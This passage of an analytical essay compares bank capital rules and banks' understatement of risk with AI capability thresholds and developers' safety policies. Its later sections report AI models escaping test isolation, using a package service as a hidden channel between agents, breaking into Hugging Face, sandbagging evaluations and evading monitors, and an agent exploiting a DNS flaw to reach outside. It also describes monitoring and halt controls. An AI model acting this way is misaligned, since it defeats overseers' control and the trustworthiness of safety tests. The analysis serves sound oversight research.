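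A bias is also hard to notice when there are few decisions. A bank with 10,000 loans and an estimated default probability of 0.75% expects 75 defaults a year. If 100 borrowers default, chance is an unlikely explanation, but defaults cluster in recessions, so a careful bank would want several years of data. An AI developer that makes three or four borderline decisions a year can't learn much from their outcomes.

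### When a bank's errors stop being marginal

The 70-cent error on one loan matters little, and unrelated errors on many loans mostly cancel out. If a bank puts half of its 1% borrowers at 0.75% and half at 1.25%, its required capital is only about 1% too low. The errors don't cancel completely because the risk-weight curve flattens as risk rises, so an overestimate adds less capital than an equal underestimate removes.

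A bias in the model affects every loan in the same direction. On $100 billion of loans, estimating every borrower's default probability at 0.75% reduces required capital from $6.6 billion to $5.9 billion. That is still a reduction of about a tenth, but the effect on the bank's safety is larger. Leaving aside the adjustment for the length of loans, the formula then puts defaults in a one-in-a-thousand year at 12.2% of borrowers, when the figure should be 14.0%. By the formula's own arithmetic, defaults will exceed 12.2% in about 1.8 years out of every thousand, so a bank that holds only the required capital would be nearly twice as likely to run out.

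Even when the capital charge is continuous, a small change in it can come with a large change in risk. A modest error in the charge's input almost doubles the chance of the outcome the charge is meant to prevent.

Banks can also share an error, for example if they all estimate default rates from the same calm decade. Ten banks with the portfolio above would together be $6.8 billion short, and they would discover it in the same recession. One bank in difficulty can sell loans to healthier competitors or raise money from investors. If ten try at once, prices fall, lending shrinks, and the losses spread to people who never dealt with any of the banks. AI developers that rely on the same tests would also share errors, and a gate would then let through every model whose risk the tests underestimated.

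For a bank near its minimum capital ratio, the same bias can hide a breach. Suppose the bank with $100 billion of these loans has $6.0 billion of capital. Its model puts risk-weighted assets at $73.6 billion and the capital ratio at 8.2%, just above the 8% minimum. With the correct default probability, risk-weighted assets would be $82.1 billion and the ratio 7.3%, and regulators would have to intervene. A bank with $9 billion of capital could make the same error and still be above the minimum. The next section covers whether banks' estimates are actually biased in their own favour.

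### How large the errors in AI tests are

The easiest error to measure is the random variation from using a limited number of questions. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing test scores, warns that a 2-point gap between two models on a few thousand questions is often noise. Testers can understate the noise if they put the same question to a model several times and treat the answers as independent. Citing earlier work by Miller, the paper reports that correctly calculated standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. At the gate in the example, a tester who believed the standard error was 5 points when it was 15 would expect to miss a model whose true score is 60 about 2% of the time, but would actually miss it 25% of the time.

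Errors can be much wider for long tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled human would need. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test had few very long tasks, that their human completion times were more often guesses, and that the model had solved nearly everything. An estimate this uncertain could not have shown whether the model was above or below a gate set at 24 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

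The human times are also uncertain. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the confidence intervals widened by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that would shift the date on which models cross a fixed gate by nearly five months. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models equally leaves their growth unchanged. A regulator could therefore set the gate relative to an earlier model on the same test (for example, four times the horizon of last year's model) instead of at a fixed number of hours.

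An uneven scale causes more trouble for continuous charges than for gates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the AI systems as tasks that take 30, but beyond that the difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A charge that added the same safeguards for each tenfold increase would add too many at the first step or too few at the second. A gate only requires models to be ranked correctly around one point, so unevenness elsewhere on the scale doesn't affect it.

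Errors also grow when an estimate of harm multiplies the probabilities of many steps. Anterola and colleagues treat a cyberattack as a chain in which every stage must succeed, and cite a test that simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes the chain 19% of the time, while one that succeeds 97% of the time completes it 38% of the time. A 2-point error at each step would therefore double both the estimated danger and a charge based on it.

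Some of the uncertainty comes from redacted and ambiguous evidence rather than from sample size. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how close Anthropic was to its research threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR put the pace at roughly twice the earlier rate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. The best estimate is therefore at the threshold, with a wide interval on both sides. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The same interval would also make a graduated obligation hard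 to set, because the right safeguards for a pace of 1.3 could be far too weak for a pace of 3.

### Data that would decide between the designs

The most valuable missing fact is how sharply harm rises around each threshold. Researchers could give a harmless version of the same dangerous task to groups helped by models just below and just above the threshold, and see whether their success rises gradually or jumps. Records of real attacks, sorted by the model the attackers used, would show whether the trials predict what happens in practice. For cyber risk, Anterola and colleagues similarly ask for incident data, more realistic attack simulations and audited measurements of how well safeguards work, to replace the values they had to assume.

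Developers could measure bias by retesting their older models with newer methods. If the later scores were close to the truth and a single original test had an error of 5 points, retesting 25 models would give the average bias to within about 2 points. Regulators would also need to know how many models score near each threshold and how much the safeguards cost. Developers could report both in confidence.

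Bank supervisors already have much of the necessary data. They could compare each bank's estimated default probabilities with actual defaults through a full recession, then check whether the banks that underestimated defaults did so in the same year and for the same kinds of borrower.

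## How each design changes the incentive to understate risk

Random errors raise a risk estimate as often as they lower it, but a firm that assesses its own risk has a reason to prefer low estimates. It can get them without falsifying anything, by choosing whichever of two accepted methods gives the lower estimate or by stopping testing once the result is good enough. How much the firm gains from a lower estimate depends on what the estimate triggers.

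### Shading a little or slipping under the line

Suppose an AI developer can understate a model's risk score, but larger understatements are harder because staff are more likely to object, outsiders are more likely to notice, and exposure would bring a larger penalty. In this invented example, understating the score by s points has an expected cost of $3 million × s², so the expected cost is $12 million for 2 points and $300 million for 10.

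Under a continuous charge of $12 million a point, the developer saves 12s and bears a cost of 3s², both in millions of dollars. The difference is largest at 2 points, and beyond that each further bit of shading costs more than it saves. With a charge of p per point and a cost of c × s², the most profitable amount is

s = p / 2c

This formula doesn't include the true score, so a developer with a nearly harmless model understates its risk by as much as a developer with a dangerous one.

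Now replace the charge with a gate at 50 that requires safeguards costing $300 million. A developer whose model is truly at 52 has to take off slightly more than 2 points. That costs about $12 million and saves $300 million, and going lower would add cost without saving any more. At 58 the cost is about $192 million, which is still worth paying. At 62 it is over $432 million, so the developer reports honestly. If crossing the gate costs J, developers understate when their models are less than

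√(J / c)

points above it, which here is 10 points.

| True score | Reported under the charge | Reported under the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 | 40 |
| 49 | 47 | 49 |
| 52 | 50 | Just under 50 |
| 58 | 56 | Just under 50 |
| 62 | 60 | 62 |

If a regulator knows that everybody understates risk by 2 points, it can add them back, and the reports still rank the models correctly. It can't correct reports this way at the gate, because a score just under 50 could belong to a model truly at 49 or at 59. It could move the gate to 40 instead. Developers with models between 40 and 50 would then report scores below 40, but those with models above 50 would find it too expensive to understate their risk that much, so the safeguards would in effect apply from 50, as intended. But an honest developer with a model at 45 would pay $300 million that a less honest competitor avoided.

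The gate is easier to audit than the charge, because auditors only need to check reports just below the threshold, whereas under the charge every report is slightly too low.

A stepped charge falls between a continuous charge and a single gate. If the obligation rises by $120 million every 10 points, its average slope is the same as the continuous charge's. Developers up to 6.3 points above a step understate their risk to get below it, and the others report honestly. If true scores are spread evenly, the average understatement is again 2 points. Steps of this size therefore don't reduce total understatement, but concentrate it among the developers just above each step.

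All these corrections assume that firms are alike. A firm that is short of money gains more from each dollar it saves, so it will understate its risk more. A regulator that adds 2 points to every firm's score will therefore still underestimate the risk at the weakest firms. Research on banks suggests that this is a serious problem.

### The penalty that makes honesty pay

Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, derives the penalty that would stop a bank from shading at all. In this model, a bank knows the probability ω that its investment will fail, and the regulator sees only the probability that the bank reports. The report determines K, the capital the bank must hold, and T, the penalty it pays if the investment fails. A bank that cares only about its average result will report the truth when

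K′(ω) = −ω × T′(ω)

K′ is the increase in required capital when reported risk rises slightly, and T′ is the corresponding change in the penalty. The minus sign is needed because the penalty must fall as reported risk rises. A slightly lower report is certain to save the bank some capital, but it exposes the bank to a larger penalty if the investment fails. The bank gains nothing from a small lie when the capital it saves equals the added penalty times the chance of paying it.

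The less likely a failure is to expose an understated report, the larger the penalty must be. If reporting one point less is worth $1 million to a bank and the investment has a 20% chance of failing, the penalty must rise by $5 million for each point of understatement. If the chance is 1%, it must rise by $100 million per point.

In one of Sizova's numerical examples, a bank that reports a 25% chance of failure funds 62% of its investment with capital and pays a penalty of 97% of the investment if it fails. A bank that reports a 50% chance needs 80% capital and pays a penalty of 40%. These risks are far higher than any real bank's, but they show that a bank that reports a lower risk pays a larger penalty if it fails. Capital and expected penalties together can't exceed what the bank has, so the regulator can't continue this pattern above a certain level of risk and has to treat all banks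 above that level the same.

Smaller penalties are enough to keep risk-averse banks from understating their risk, because these banks give a possible penalty more weight than its average cost. A regulator who overestimates banks' risk aversion will set penalties too low, and Sizova concludes from banks' behaviour that regulators have made this mistake.

Under a gate, the same condition requires the penalty to jump by enough to match the jump in the obligation. If safeguards cost $300 million and a false report has a 10% chance of being detected, the penalty for reporting just under the line must be $3 billion. That is hard to impose on a developer that reported 49 for a model whose true score was 51, because an honest test could easily have produced the same error. Under the charge of $12 million a point, the penalty for understating by 2 points would be $240 million. Because a charge requires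 only a modest penalty for a small understatement, it is more believable that a regulator will impose it.

### Backtesting zones

For trading risk, the Basel Committee's penalty depends on backtesting. A breach is a day on which a bank loses more than its VaR. At the 99% level, an accurate model should produce about 2.5 breaches in a year of 250 trading days. Supervisors sort banks into three zones by their breaches over the past year, and the zone affects the multiplier that turns VaR into required capital:

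| Breaches in the past year | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

In the green zone, supervisors leave the model alone. In the yellow zone, the bank has to show its model is sound, and supervisors can demand much more detailed trading data. In the red zone, they presume the model is inaccurate and can make the bank use the regulators' more expensive standard formula. Even an accurate model has about an 11% chance of producing five or more breaches, which is one reason to start with a mild penalty.

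The multiplier alone is too weak to make honesty pay. Suppose a bank's true VaR is $20 million, its trading results follow a normal distribution, and it keeps permission to use its model whatever happens. Its average charge would then be:

| VaR understated by | Expected breaches a year | Average capital charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | $61 million |
| 10% | 4.5 | $59 million |
| 20% | 7.8 | $59 million |
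| 30% | 12.9 | $55 million |

Every understatement in the table leaves the bank with a lower charge than honest reporting would. The multiplier can rise by only a third, so a bank that understates its VaR by 30% still has a lower charge after the full surcharge. It also gets the saving at once and pays the surcharge in later quarters, when capital may be easier to raise. The real deterrents are therefore supervisors' scrutiny and a gate, the threat of losing the model.

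Sizova warns that the newer market-risk standard weakens the incentive to report risk truthfully because it halves the surcharges, to between 0.20 and 0.50. But the basic multiplier also halves, from 3 to 1.5, so the largest surcharge is still a third of the basic charge.

### German loans under two sets of rules

Germany's introduction of internal credit models in 2007 resembled an experiment. Large banks moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. So for several years, a company could have loans from two banks that both estimated its probability of default (PD), while only one estimate affected required capital.

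Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used loan records from the German central bank to compare banks' estimates of borrowers' probability of default. For the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22–29% lower when it determined how much capital the bank had to hold. This reduced the capital requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5–17.5%.

In an earlier working paper of the same title, Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that the estimates banks used for regulation underpredicted actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The 2021 version found no such bias in the same banks' estimates for loans still under the old rules. If regulators had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, required capital for the modelled loans would have been €34.7 billion higher, an increase of 76%.

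The gap appeared in every year to 2012, through a downturn and a recovery, so bad luck in the financial crisis doesn't explain it well. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under their own models, which suggests they knew the borrowers were riskier than the PDs implied.

The results match the shading model in two ways. Banks understated risk across the whole range of borrowers, not only near a threshold, and they understated it most for the safest borrowers, for whom the capital formula is steepest. Banks with little spare capital also reported lower probabilities of default for the same company than banks with more.

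How the bias arose is less clear. A borrower's PD didn't change significantly when an existing loan moved to the new rules, so banks didn't simply lower their estimates for old loans. But PDs fell short of actual default rates in 2010 by about 1 percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. They suggest that banks may have had less reason to include unfavourable impressions of a borrower that supervisors couldn't verify, which would bias the estimates without anyone changing a figure.

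### Several banks, one loan

American data make it possible to compare banks' PD estimates without waiting for defaults. In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to the same borrower. They should all report about the same PD, because it describes the borrower rather than the bank.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than other members of the same syndicate. This also held when they compared each bank with itself over time, so the pattern can't be explained only by bolder banks holding less capital and worrying less about borrowers. The link with capital was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. Risk estimates from weakly capitalised banks also explained loan interest rates less well, which suggests that the estimates left out some of what the banks knew. The data come from a US supervisory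 programme. A preliminary version of the study, Plosser and Santos (2014), *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013.

The finding about risky loans is hard to reconcile with the German one. Behn and colleagues expected the most understatement for safe borrowers, because a small reduction in the PD saves the most capital there. The 2014 version by Plosser and Santos expected more for risky borrowers, because a bank has to lower their PDs further to save the same amount. Both explanations start from the same capital curve, and each fits its own data. The simple shading model supports the German prediction, while the American one makes sense if a bank has a fixed amount of capital to save and lowers PDs until it has saved that amount. Because the incentive to save capital can explain either pattern, finding one of them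 gives little support to that explanation.

Some banks in the sample were still on a trial run, during which their estimates didn't yet affect required capital. In presentation slides, Plosser and Santos report that the results hold even when the sample is limited to these banks. The banks may have been preparing for when their estimates would count, but the results may also have causes other than an immediate capital saving.

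Much of the disagreement between banks' risk estimates may not be deliberate. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, examined syndicated loans at nine large US banks and found that their estimated probabilities of default (PDs) differed substantially, but that only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. This tempers the findings of the misreporting studies, but the comparison would miss any understatement shared equally by all nine banks, because the median would be too low as well.

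### Trading losses when capital is thin

A trading desk's risk estimate can be checked sooner, because each day's result shows whether the loss exceeded the VaR. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected VaR figures and breaches from the public reports of 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. The main sample has 497 bank-quarters, each covering one bank for one quarter.

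The design relies on the fact that a bank's losses should exceed its 99% VaR on only one trading day in a hundred, or about 0.63 days a quarter, however much risk the bank takes. If losses exceed VaR more often when a bank is short of capital, greater risk-taking can't be the whole explanation, because a sound model would have raised the VaR too.

When a bank's equity relative to its assets fell by one standard deviation (a typical-sized variation in the sample), it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. The average was 0.54 breaches per quarter. The calculation allows for lasting differences between banks and for market shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate that, under simplifying assumptions, a bank with this much less equity reports a VaR about 20% too low.

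The effect was larger after a fall in the bank's share price, when new equity is harder to raise, and at banks with large trading businesses. It was largest in the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when the same fall in equity was associated with 4.35 more breaches. The estimates were therefore least reliable during the crisis, when regulators most needed them. A regulator that corrected every bank's VaR by one fixed amount would have been too strict in 2005, when breaches were rare, and too lenient in 2008.

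### On either side of the first line

Begley and colleagues also used the zones to compare banks with different incentives. A green-zone bank that might soon reach its fifth breach has a strong reason to be careful, because crossing into yellow brings inspections, paperwork and a higher multiplier. A yellow-zone bank already faces many of those consequences, so it has less to lose from another breach, but it still saves capital by reporting a lower VaR.

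They sorted banks by their breaches over the previous three quarters. The next quarter would probably add about one more, so banks with two or three breaches could expect to finish the year in green, and those with four to seven in yellow. In that next quarter, the first group averaged 0.50 breaches and the second 2.48. The link between low equity and later breaches was also stronger in the second group.

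If this reflects incentives, a step restrains firms that are still below it but has much less effect on those that have crossed it. The multiplier keeps rising through the yellow zone, but in smaller steps than the first. The fifth breach adds 0.40 and brings in the inspectors, while the sixth adds only 0.10. A bank short of capital may accept that small increase in return for understating its risk.

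A simpler explanation is that some banks had poor models. A bank unprepared for the financial crisis would lose money, which would reduce its equity, and it would keep having breaches until it fixed its model. It would look like a bank that had deliberately understated its risk to save capital.

Begley and colleagues reply that large banks update their models often, so the effect of an unexpected shock should fade. Their main result holds when they drop 2007, the year volatility first jumped, and when they control for each bank's recent breaches. They also argue that model quality should not change abruptly between four breaches and five. When they tested artificial thresholds at other breach counts, they found nothing notable.

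These replies make the incentive explanation more likely than not, but the evidence has weak points. Only 24 observations fall in the yellow group. Banks with more past breaches probably do have worse models on average, so some of the fivefold difference may come from a steady decline in model quality across the two groups. Most of the main result also comes from the crisis. Without the period from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, the link between equity and breaches disappears after controlling for differences between banks and quarters. Stepped penalties may well lose their deterrent effect in this way, but a regulator shouldn't design a penalty schedule around the exact factor of five.

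### Choosing the method

A bank can lower its VaR without misstating anything, because supervisors accept several ways of calculating it. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, recorded three such choices at 17 large banks between 2002 and 2019:

| Choice | Effect on reported risk |
|---|---|
| Simulating many random scenarios, instead of relying only on past market movements | About 10% higher |
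| Scaling up a one-day VaR to ten days, instead of calculating ten days directly | About 13% higher |
| Using more than the required one year of past data | About 50% higher |

The last figure is the least reliable. Only one bank changed its data period, so the comparison is effectively between different banks, which may differ in other ways.

Banks with little equity were about 30% less likely to make the conservative choices. Outside crises, the less conservative methods saved capital without producing enough breaches to trigger the surcharge. A bank must average at least 1.25 breaches a quarter to reach the yellow zone, and the sample average was 0.35. The forthcoming finance journal version, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026), adds that banks using the less conservative simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported less of it.

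Supervision seems to limit this. Some model changes need a supervisor's approval. Low-equity banks were no more likely than others to make an approved switch to a looser model, although they were less likely to switch to a tighter one. In countries with more supervisors per bank, weak and strong banks chose more similar methods.

In Sizova's data, the same banks disclosed 252 model revisions, of which 146 lowered the capital requirement and 96 raised it. Where banks published the amounts, loosening a model reduced required capital by an average of $126 million, and tightening one added only $52 million. The surcharge for breaches averaged just $11 million of capital a quarter.

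Sizova concludes that the surcharge is negligible for most banks, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. The $126 million is averaged over quarters in which a bank loosened its model, while the $11 million surcharge is averaged over all quarters. The surcharge applied in only about a tenth of cases, so it was probably around $110 million when it did apply. That is substantial, but it was rare enough that a bank could reasonably expect to avoid it.

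Sizova finds that each additional breach in the past year made a bank about 10 percentage points less likely to revise its model, although backtesting is meant to make banks repair their models after a run of breaches. Revisions were associated with fewer breaches on average, but revisions made once the surcharge applied were associated with about four times as many. The explanation that banks' models are poor applies here too, because banks usually pay the surcharge in turbulent markets, when even a good revision may fail. At the very least, the surcharge doesn't reliably lead to better models.

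*Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), a review of this research, favours simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores the bank's risk estimates. Under a leverage ratio, a bank can't reduce its capital requirement by understating risk, but it needs as much capital for a safe loan as for a dangerous one. The review also finds that banks have less discretion when their supervisors are more distant.

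### What carries over to AI

Nobody can backtest an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe the way banks backtest VaR. If a developer puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 a year and the true figure is 1 in 1,000, most likely no catastrophe will occur to reveal the error. Banks understated risk even though supervisors could check their estimates, so there is little reason to expect AI developers to be more candid when nobody can check theirs.

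Penalties alone fall far short under Sizova's condition. If only a catastrophe could expose a false report, and the chance of one was 1 in 1,000, the penalty would have to be a thousand times what the developer saved. A developer that saved $300 million on safeguards would have to owe $300 billion, and the catastrophe might already have ruined it. An audit with a 25% chance of detecting the understatement would reduce the necessary penalty to $1.2 billion. California's SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, so with savings that large, nearly all the deterrence would have to come from fear of lawsuits and lost customers.

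Regulators could backtest a developer's predictions about smaller, more frequent events. The developer could forecast how many times outside testers will get past its misuse filters in 1,000 hours, or what share of staged attacks its monitors will miss, and an auditor could compare the forecasts with the results. If the forecasts were consistently too favourable, the regulator would have grounds to distrust the same team's estimates of rarer harms. Backtesting would show whether the team tends to err in its own favour, but not whether its catastrophe estimate was right.

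The bank studies also suggest checks that don't depend on observed losses. Several evaluators could separately test the same AI model, as members of a lending syndicate rate the same borrower, although they would miss any error they all shared. Developers often measure the same ability for different purposes, so a regulator could compare the scores a developer gives customers with those it uses to decide on safeguards. Higher scores in the sales material would be a sign of understated risk, like the high interest rates on supposedly safe loans in the German comparison.

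The banking evidence on methods probably applies most directly to AI. A model's score on a test of dangerous ability depends on how hard the testers try, including which tools they give the model, how many attempts they allow and how long they spend improving their instructions. A developer that stops early gets a lower score without reporting anything false. Before testing starts, regulators could set a minimum level of effort, much as the Basel Committee requires at least a year of market data. But a minimum isn't enough if developers' choices beyond it still change the score a lot, as banks' choices did for VaR.

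Banks understated risk most when capital was hardest to raise. The comparable moment for an AI developer is when a delay would hurt it most, for example just after a competitor's release. Begley and colleagues suggest making penalties for banks depend on how scarce capital is, and AI regulators could similarly do more audits when competition is most intense.

Whether a developer past a release gate still has a reason to understate risk depends on whether further obligations lie above that gate. Yellow-zone banks still had a reason to understate risk because every dollar of VaR added to their capital requirement. An AI developer whose model has crossed the only gate avoids no further obligations by understating how far past it the model is, so it can be frank. If obligations keep rising above the gate or a second gate lies ahead, the developer again has a reason to understate risk. It also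 has little more to lose by doing so if all the inspections and publicity came with the first gate. A schedule with several levels therefore needs new scrutiny at each one.

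## What AI developers have done near their own thresholds

The bank studies cover thousands of loans and trading days, but only a few AI companies have made a few relevant decisions, so the evidence on AI has to come from individual cases. In the simple incentive model, a developer whose AI model is slightly over a threshold reports a score slightly under it. In the best-documented cases, however, developers treated a model as over the threshold before they could prove that it was. Such cases are more likely to become public, because a developer that tested lightly and stayed below a threshold would have had nothing to announce.

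### Anthropic applies safeguards without proof

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, was a series of gates. If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). It committed to pause development and release if it couldn't. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the later levels largely open, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It hoped the policy would push its own staff to finish safeguards in time for each launch, and that competitors would adopt similar rules, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did within months.

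The first serious test came in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model passed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it couldn't rule that out, so it applied ASL-3 safeguards. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, which check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic later wrote that it had managed this alone and at reasonable cost.

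Anthropic had also made the standard slightly easier to meet before treating the threshold as crossed. Eight days before the launch, version 2.2 of the policy narrowed the ASL-3 security requirements so that they no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced much of this scheme with version 3.0 of the policy. One reason was what it calls the "zone of ambiguity", in which a model passes the quick biology tests but nobody can show that it is dangerous. Applying safeguards when in doubt addresses the risk from Anthropic's own model but does little to persuade competitors and governments to act, because the company can't point to anything definite that has happened.

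The other reasons concern politics and the difficulty of building safeguards. Anthropic had hoped that governments would respond as models crossed thresholds, but American policy turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that one company could build the strongest safeguards alone. For example, it cites the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". That standard is meant to stop priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

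The new version relies on risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding public goals that Anthropic grades itself on. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems, probably automated, that finds more flaws than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme do.

In an assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, found that the company had kept all its existing safeguards but weakened its promises about future ones:

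| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied promise to pause if safeguards can't keep risk acceptable | No such promise |
| Protecting model weights from theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment at a later level | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| First threshold for automated research | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | AI doubles the pace of progress |
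| Duty at that threshold | Make an affirmative case that risk is acceptable | Pursue the roadmap's goals |

Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, without explanation. Cyber had never been a formal category in the policy, only an ability that Anthropic was still assessing. The timing looks poor in hindsight, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that by August Anthropic had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests.

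Williams and Freund at first viewed the new policy rather negatively. They thought dropping the promise to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise probably attracts more scrutiny than a report that admits to high risk and defends the release anyway. Williams and Freund became more positive as they studied the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used an exception that applied when competitors were reckless. The exception would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund concluded that it was better for Anthropic to admit that it wouldn't keep the promise. They still worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments but not the reports, and that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges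 its own progress and decides what to redact.

They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models, although none of its thresholds required this. Dropping the promise had left the company free to decide when a pause starts and ends.

### OpenAI and the model it didn't monitor

OpenAI also acted on suspicion. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold for biology. By that December, it was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a high risk, according to a short Bloomberg report, Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025). In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity.

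In July 2026, OpenAI's models did more than the company had expected during an internal cybersecurity test. They got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main model involved was a research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never planned to release. According to the Japanese article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the models wrote files to an internal service for software packages and used them as a message board between agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. The same service gave them a route to the internet.

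OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model. At the time, it concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, which were staff use of frontier models and frontier training runs. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the gap arose because the company had underestimated what the model could do. This is the clearest public case of a low estimate leading to weak safeguards, though nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted the estimate to be low. A graduated monitoring duty might well have failed too, because it would have depended on the same estimate.

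### From suspicion to release in under four weeks

OpenAI's response to the break-in overlapped with its discovery that GPT-6 Astra might meet the Critical threshold. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule this out, and suspended internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet tighter security requirements. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and it said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, declared on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, and released the model two days later.

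The threshold therefore changed Astra's safeguards and delayed parts of its development and release, but didn't stop the release. OpenAI said the cost and the delays to its research were great. It also had some evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor. In tests modelled on the July incident, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

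When OpenAI instructed Astra to perform badly on an evaluation and evade its monitors, the model could do so without detection. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions in general. But a model that can hide its abilities could score below a capability threshold even if its developer tests honestly, which makes all such tests harder to rely on.

### What OpenAI put in place by November

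On 20 September, soon after the new controls were introduced, an agent working on a search task found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

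*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, organises the safeguards by stage:

| Stage | How OpenAI uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in sealed environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff use it in their ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

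OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) alone to prevent harm during research, so it relies on isolating the model and has its own strongest models look for ways out. A central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stops if that system fails. Using a model internally is much riskier than researching it in isolation, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code.

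A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold release, according to 日本時事新聞.

Part of the trigger has moved from what a model can do to where the company uses it. This makes some duties harder to avoid, because a capability score depends on how hard the testers try, while whether staff have a model on their work computers does not. These controls would apply to the research model that broke into Hugging Face even if OpenAI underrated its capabilities, provided that the company counted it as a frontier model. The reviews still depend on judgment. On 28 September, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

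The new stages also haven't replaced the old thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the day before the November post, still sorts its capability tests by the High and Critical thresholds.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

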